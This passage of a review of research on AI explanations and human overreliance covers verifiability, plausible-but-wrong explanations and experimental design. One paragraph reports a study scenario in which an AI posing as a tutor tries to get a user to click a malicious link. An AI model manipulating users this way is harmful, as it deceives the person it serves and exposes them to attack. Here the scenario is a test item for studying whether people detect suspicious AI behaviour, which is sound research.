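The gain was significant when the model was right (p = .006) but not when it was wrong (p = .21), which the researchers call overreliance. That term is strong, given that accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong. The difference between the two gains is also just short of significance by a rough calculation (p of about .09). Nobody saw the suggestions without explanations, so the suggestions alone may have produced the whole effect.

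How people used the suggestions is better evidence of overreliance. When the model was wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Those who did were right only 22% of the time, presumably when they had picked a correct second suggestion, while those who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time.

The researchers read through the questions to see where suggestions had helped. On long stories, people often knew what to look for after seeing a suggestion, and finding the relevant passage took far less work than rereading everything. On 24 questions, most unaided people missed the correct answer, but people accepted it when it was suggested. Ten of these questions were about stories. On 15 other questions, most unaided people were right, but most people who saw two wrong suggestions were wrong. Several of these questions were tedious, such as deeply nested true-or-false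 expressions. A patient person can work these out alone, but a suggestion gave people a reason to stop working.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues conclude that a suggestion helps when checking it takes less effort than doubting one's own first answer. This improves on the maze account because it covers people who are already happy with their answer. But the researchers judged the effort by reading the questions after they knew the results, and did not measure how long a check took, so their examples illustrate the effort account but don't test it.

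### Fok and Weld on verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer, either by confirming that it is right or by discovering that it is wrong. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer. According to the paper, this may help an engineer repair the system, but it seldom helps anyone determine whether a particular answer is right.

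Good explanations have been compared to the certificates that computer scientists use for hard problems. Deciding whether a large map can be coloured with three colours, so that no two neighbouring countries match, can take an enormous search. Checking a map that is already coloured only requires looking along each border once. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

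Two of their examples use highlighted text as the explanation. In one, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the other, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It wrongly answers yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can't check this answer from the highlighted words alone because it depends on the rest of the review.

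Verifiability is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld expect that a path covering 90% of the way through a maze would still save enough work to be useful. Verifiability also depends on the question. If the task is to say which of three exits is closest, and the AI draws a path to one of them, the path shows that this exit can be reached but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, while the shortest paths to all three exits would. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, which would be a good test of the theory.

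Some answers can't be verified, whatever explanation the AI gives. For example, a person can't check a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because it depends on events that haven't happened. Even when an answer can be verified, the person needs to know enough about the task to recognise a good one.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five reached complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three people had done as well with predictions and confidence scores alone. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the outcomes were already known, and the decision required judgment, since written reasons appear in both groups. The list also records only whether person and AI together beat either alone, so it can't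 show whether verifiable explanations helped people accept right answers, reject wrong ones or both.

The theory explains the results for mazes and source links, and why feature-based explanations so often fail. It does not by itself explain why unverifiable explanations do harm. To explain that harm, Fok and Weld add that explanations tend to make people trust an AI whether or not it is right, as in the persuasion account. Most of the results in the table fit the two accounts combined, in which an explanation helps if people can check it and otherwise persuades them to trust the AI.

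The job applicant result is harder to explain, because participants had both the chart and the CV and could compare a negative bar with a good grade in seconds. An explanation can make a check possible, but people still have to carry it out, and nothing in the chart prompted them to.

### Confirming a right answer and catching a wrong one

The two halves of verification require different things, and a short problem shows why. A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? The right answer is £100, because the discount was 20% of the original price. Here are four invented explanations that an AI might give.

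| AI's answer | Explanation | What a reader finds on checking it |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | Taking 20% off £100 leaves £80. | The sum is correct, and it proves the answer. |
| £96 | Taking 20% off £96 leaves £80. | The sum is false, because it leaves £76.80. |
| £96 | 20% of £80 is £16, and £80 + £16 = £96. | Both sums are correct, but the answer is wrong. |
| £100 | 20% of £80 is £20, and £80 + £20 = £100. | The first sum is false, but the answer is right. |

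The explanations in the first two rows substitute the proposed price into the question. A reader who can calculate a percentage will confirm the right answer and catch the wrong one, even without knowing how to solve the problem.

The error in the third explanation is hard to spot because every sum is correct and the false assumption, that the discount was 20% of the sale price, is unstated. To catch it, a reader has to ask what the 20% is a percentage of, and nothing in the explanation prompts that question. Checking the arithmetic more carefully would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Fok and Weld call such explanations plausible but wrong, and think they are the main reason explanations so rarely reveal errors.

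In the last row, the AI's answer is correct, but its explanation contains a false sum. A reader who spots the error and rejects the answer makes the wrong decision despite checking the explanation correctly, because a false step invalidates an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Similarly, a route that crosses a wall in a maze doesn't prove that its exit is unreachable. In the maze experiment, the researchers made sure that the exit was unreachable whenever the route crossed a wall.

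Confirming an answer therefore means following a sound argument to its end, and everything the reader needs is on the page. Catching a wrong answer can take any of three things:

- **A false step.** This is the easiest error to find in principle, since one is enough to sink the argument. In practice, people overlooked most of the contradictions in chatbot explanations.
- **A missing fact.** The reader needs information that the explanation leaves out, such as the end of the film review. Retrieved passages and source links can supply it.
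- **A better alternative.** Someone who has considered only £96 may find it reasonable, but not after seeing that 20% off £100 leaves exactly £80. The law-school texts may have worked in this way.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found an extreme case of a missing fact when they tested another form of help, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones. In one conversation, an AI posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click on a malicious link, and participants had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor's behaviour. The individual gardening answers may well have been right, but the final answers were wrong for every conversation of this kind in the comparison.

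Research on human groups suggests the same asymmetry. Fok and Weld draw on older psychological work on when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group must share a system of words or mathematics and have enough information. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise the solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it. These conditions concern recognising a right answer, and they don't ensure that a group will notice a mistake in a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

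Most explanations in the table raised accuracy when the AI was right, but this doesn't show that people are better at confirming answers than at catching errors. A person who accepts a correct answer without reading the explanation scores as well as one who checks every line, so higher agreement with correct predictions isn't evidence that anyone verified them. Researchers can distinguish people who check the explanation from people who simply trust the AI only when its prediction is wrong.

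Catching an error also leaves the problem unsolved. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Perfect explanations tell them whenever it is wrong, and they then have to answer alone. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. Their accuracy with the AI is

Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

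Suppose two people detect every error a model makes, but one of them corrects only half because detecting an error doesn't always reveal the right answer. An explanation that exposes errors will therefore help people correct many more errors on a task they can do themselves, such as solving a maze, than on one they can't, such as naming a rare bird.

### The person's first answer

An explanation may also work by changing how people see their own answer. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, using 4,302 US crowd workers in 2019. Each worker read a sentence from a radiology report and said whether it described something normal or abnormal. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and the rest saw both the prediction and the words that had led to it, such as "normal" and "clear".

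The researchers wanted to know what happens when someone's first reading is wrong, but they didn't ask participants for a first reading. Instead, they used the majority vote of three people in the group without AI, so a "wrong first reading" means that most of those three people misread the sentence. The results below are for those sentences and are also majority votes.

| The AI was | Accuracy with prediction alone | Accuracy with explanation |
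|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

Explanations thus helped whether the AI was right or wrong. The highlighted words gave people a reason to accept correct predictions they might otherwise have rejected, and could expose the AI's poor reasoning when it was wrong. In some of these cases, the AI had labeled a sentence abnormal because of words such as "left" and "canal", which don't indicate whether a patient is healthy. Genc and colleagues suggest that a weak argument for an opinion people already hold can make them reconsider it.

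This is direct but limited evidence against pure persuasion, which would have pulled people further towards the wrong answer. The published percentages and totals imply that when the advice was wrong, people were right on 10 of 20 group decisions with explanations and 5 of 20 without, a difference with a two-sided p-value of about .1. When the advice was right, they were right on 64 of 72 decisions with explanations and 55 of 72 without, which is just significant.

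The claim that explanations matter more when the first reading is wrong has even weaker support. Explanations had a significant effect for misread sentences and not for the others, but the two effects don't differ significantly (p of about .26 in a rough calculation). In Genc and colleagues' regression, explanations had a clear benefit when the AI's confidence was low and almost none when it was high, although they also write that explanations worked better when the AI was confident.

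The paper doesn't separate right from wrong advice for sentences that people had read correctly, so it leaves out the most dangerous combination, in which a person starts out right and the AI is wrong. The medical students' results include this case. Explaining wrong advice led to a drop of 14.4 points when the student's first diagnosis was right and 1.3 points when it was wrong.

Those two figures imply that the difficulty of a task can change the apparent harm even if everyone responds to explanations in the same way. If people start out right on 10% of the cases the AI gets wrong, explanations lower their accuracy on those cases by 0.1 × 14.4 + 0.9 × 1.3, or about 2.6 points. If they start out right on 90%, the loss is about 13 points. A researcher comparing a hard task with an easy one could mistake this for a difference in how persuasive the explanations were.

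Confidence in the first answer also matters. In the staged study of visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked people how sure they were before showing them the AI's answer. The odds of switching to a conflicting answer fell by about 42% with each extra point on the five-point confidence scale, and the drop was nearly the same whether the AI's explanation was written reasons or a heat map. An AI can therefore sway people more on tasks where they feel unsure, whether it is right or wrong.

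The first-answer account alone does not predict whether an explanation will move people towards the model's answer or away from it. Poor highlighted words seem to have made readers of radiology reports less likely to accept a wrong answer, while fluent clinical reasons made students more likely to accept one. Explaining the difference also requires considering verifiability, or how easily people can check the explanation. Someone with no medical training can see that a highlighted word like "left" is not a symptom, but a student may not know enough to see what is wrong with a plausible diagnosis.

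### Choices made by the experimenter

Some of the variation between tasks comes from ceiling and floor effects rather than psychology. These effects limit how much an explanation can help, as in the small mazes, but they can't turn a loss into a gain, so they don't explain why some effects in the table are positive and others negative.

The share of wrong predictions affects the overall result more directly. Six of the explanations in the table illustrate this. They are the written ones for used cars, surprising facts, chatbot sentences, medical cases and moles, and the boxes on bird photographs. If people had responded in the same way at every level of AI accuracy, all but those for chatbot sentences and moles would have raised overall accuracy with an AI that was right half the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the conclusion would have reversed for three of the six. The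 explanations for chatbot sentences and moles would have helped, and the boxes on bird photographs would have done slight harm.

The AI's accuracy also affects whether following a wrong prediction should count as a mistake. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person should follow the AI when unsure, but the usual definition calls this overreliance if the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging people by whether they could have expected the AI to do better than themselves. By that standard, many people who accepted a wrong answer from a fairly accurate AI behaved sensibly. If an experimenter makes the AI wrong half the time without telling participants, the experiment measures how people cope with an AI that is less accurate than they believe.

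Experimenters also choose which errors people see, and the figures for wrong predictions are averages over those errors. Every wrong route in the mazes went through a wall, whereas the questions about surprising facts made wrong answers unusually believable. If the wrong routes had all been passable but led to an exit that wasn't the nearest, highlighted paths might have increased overreliance.
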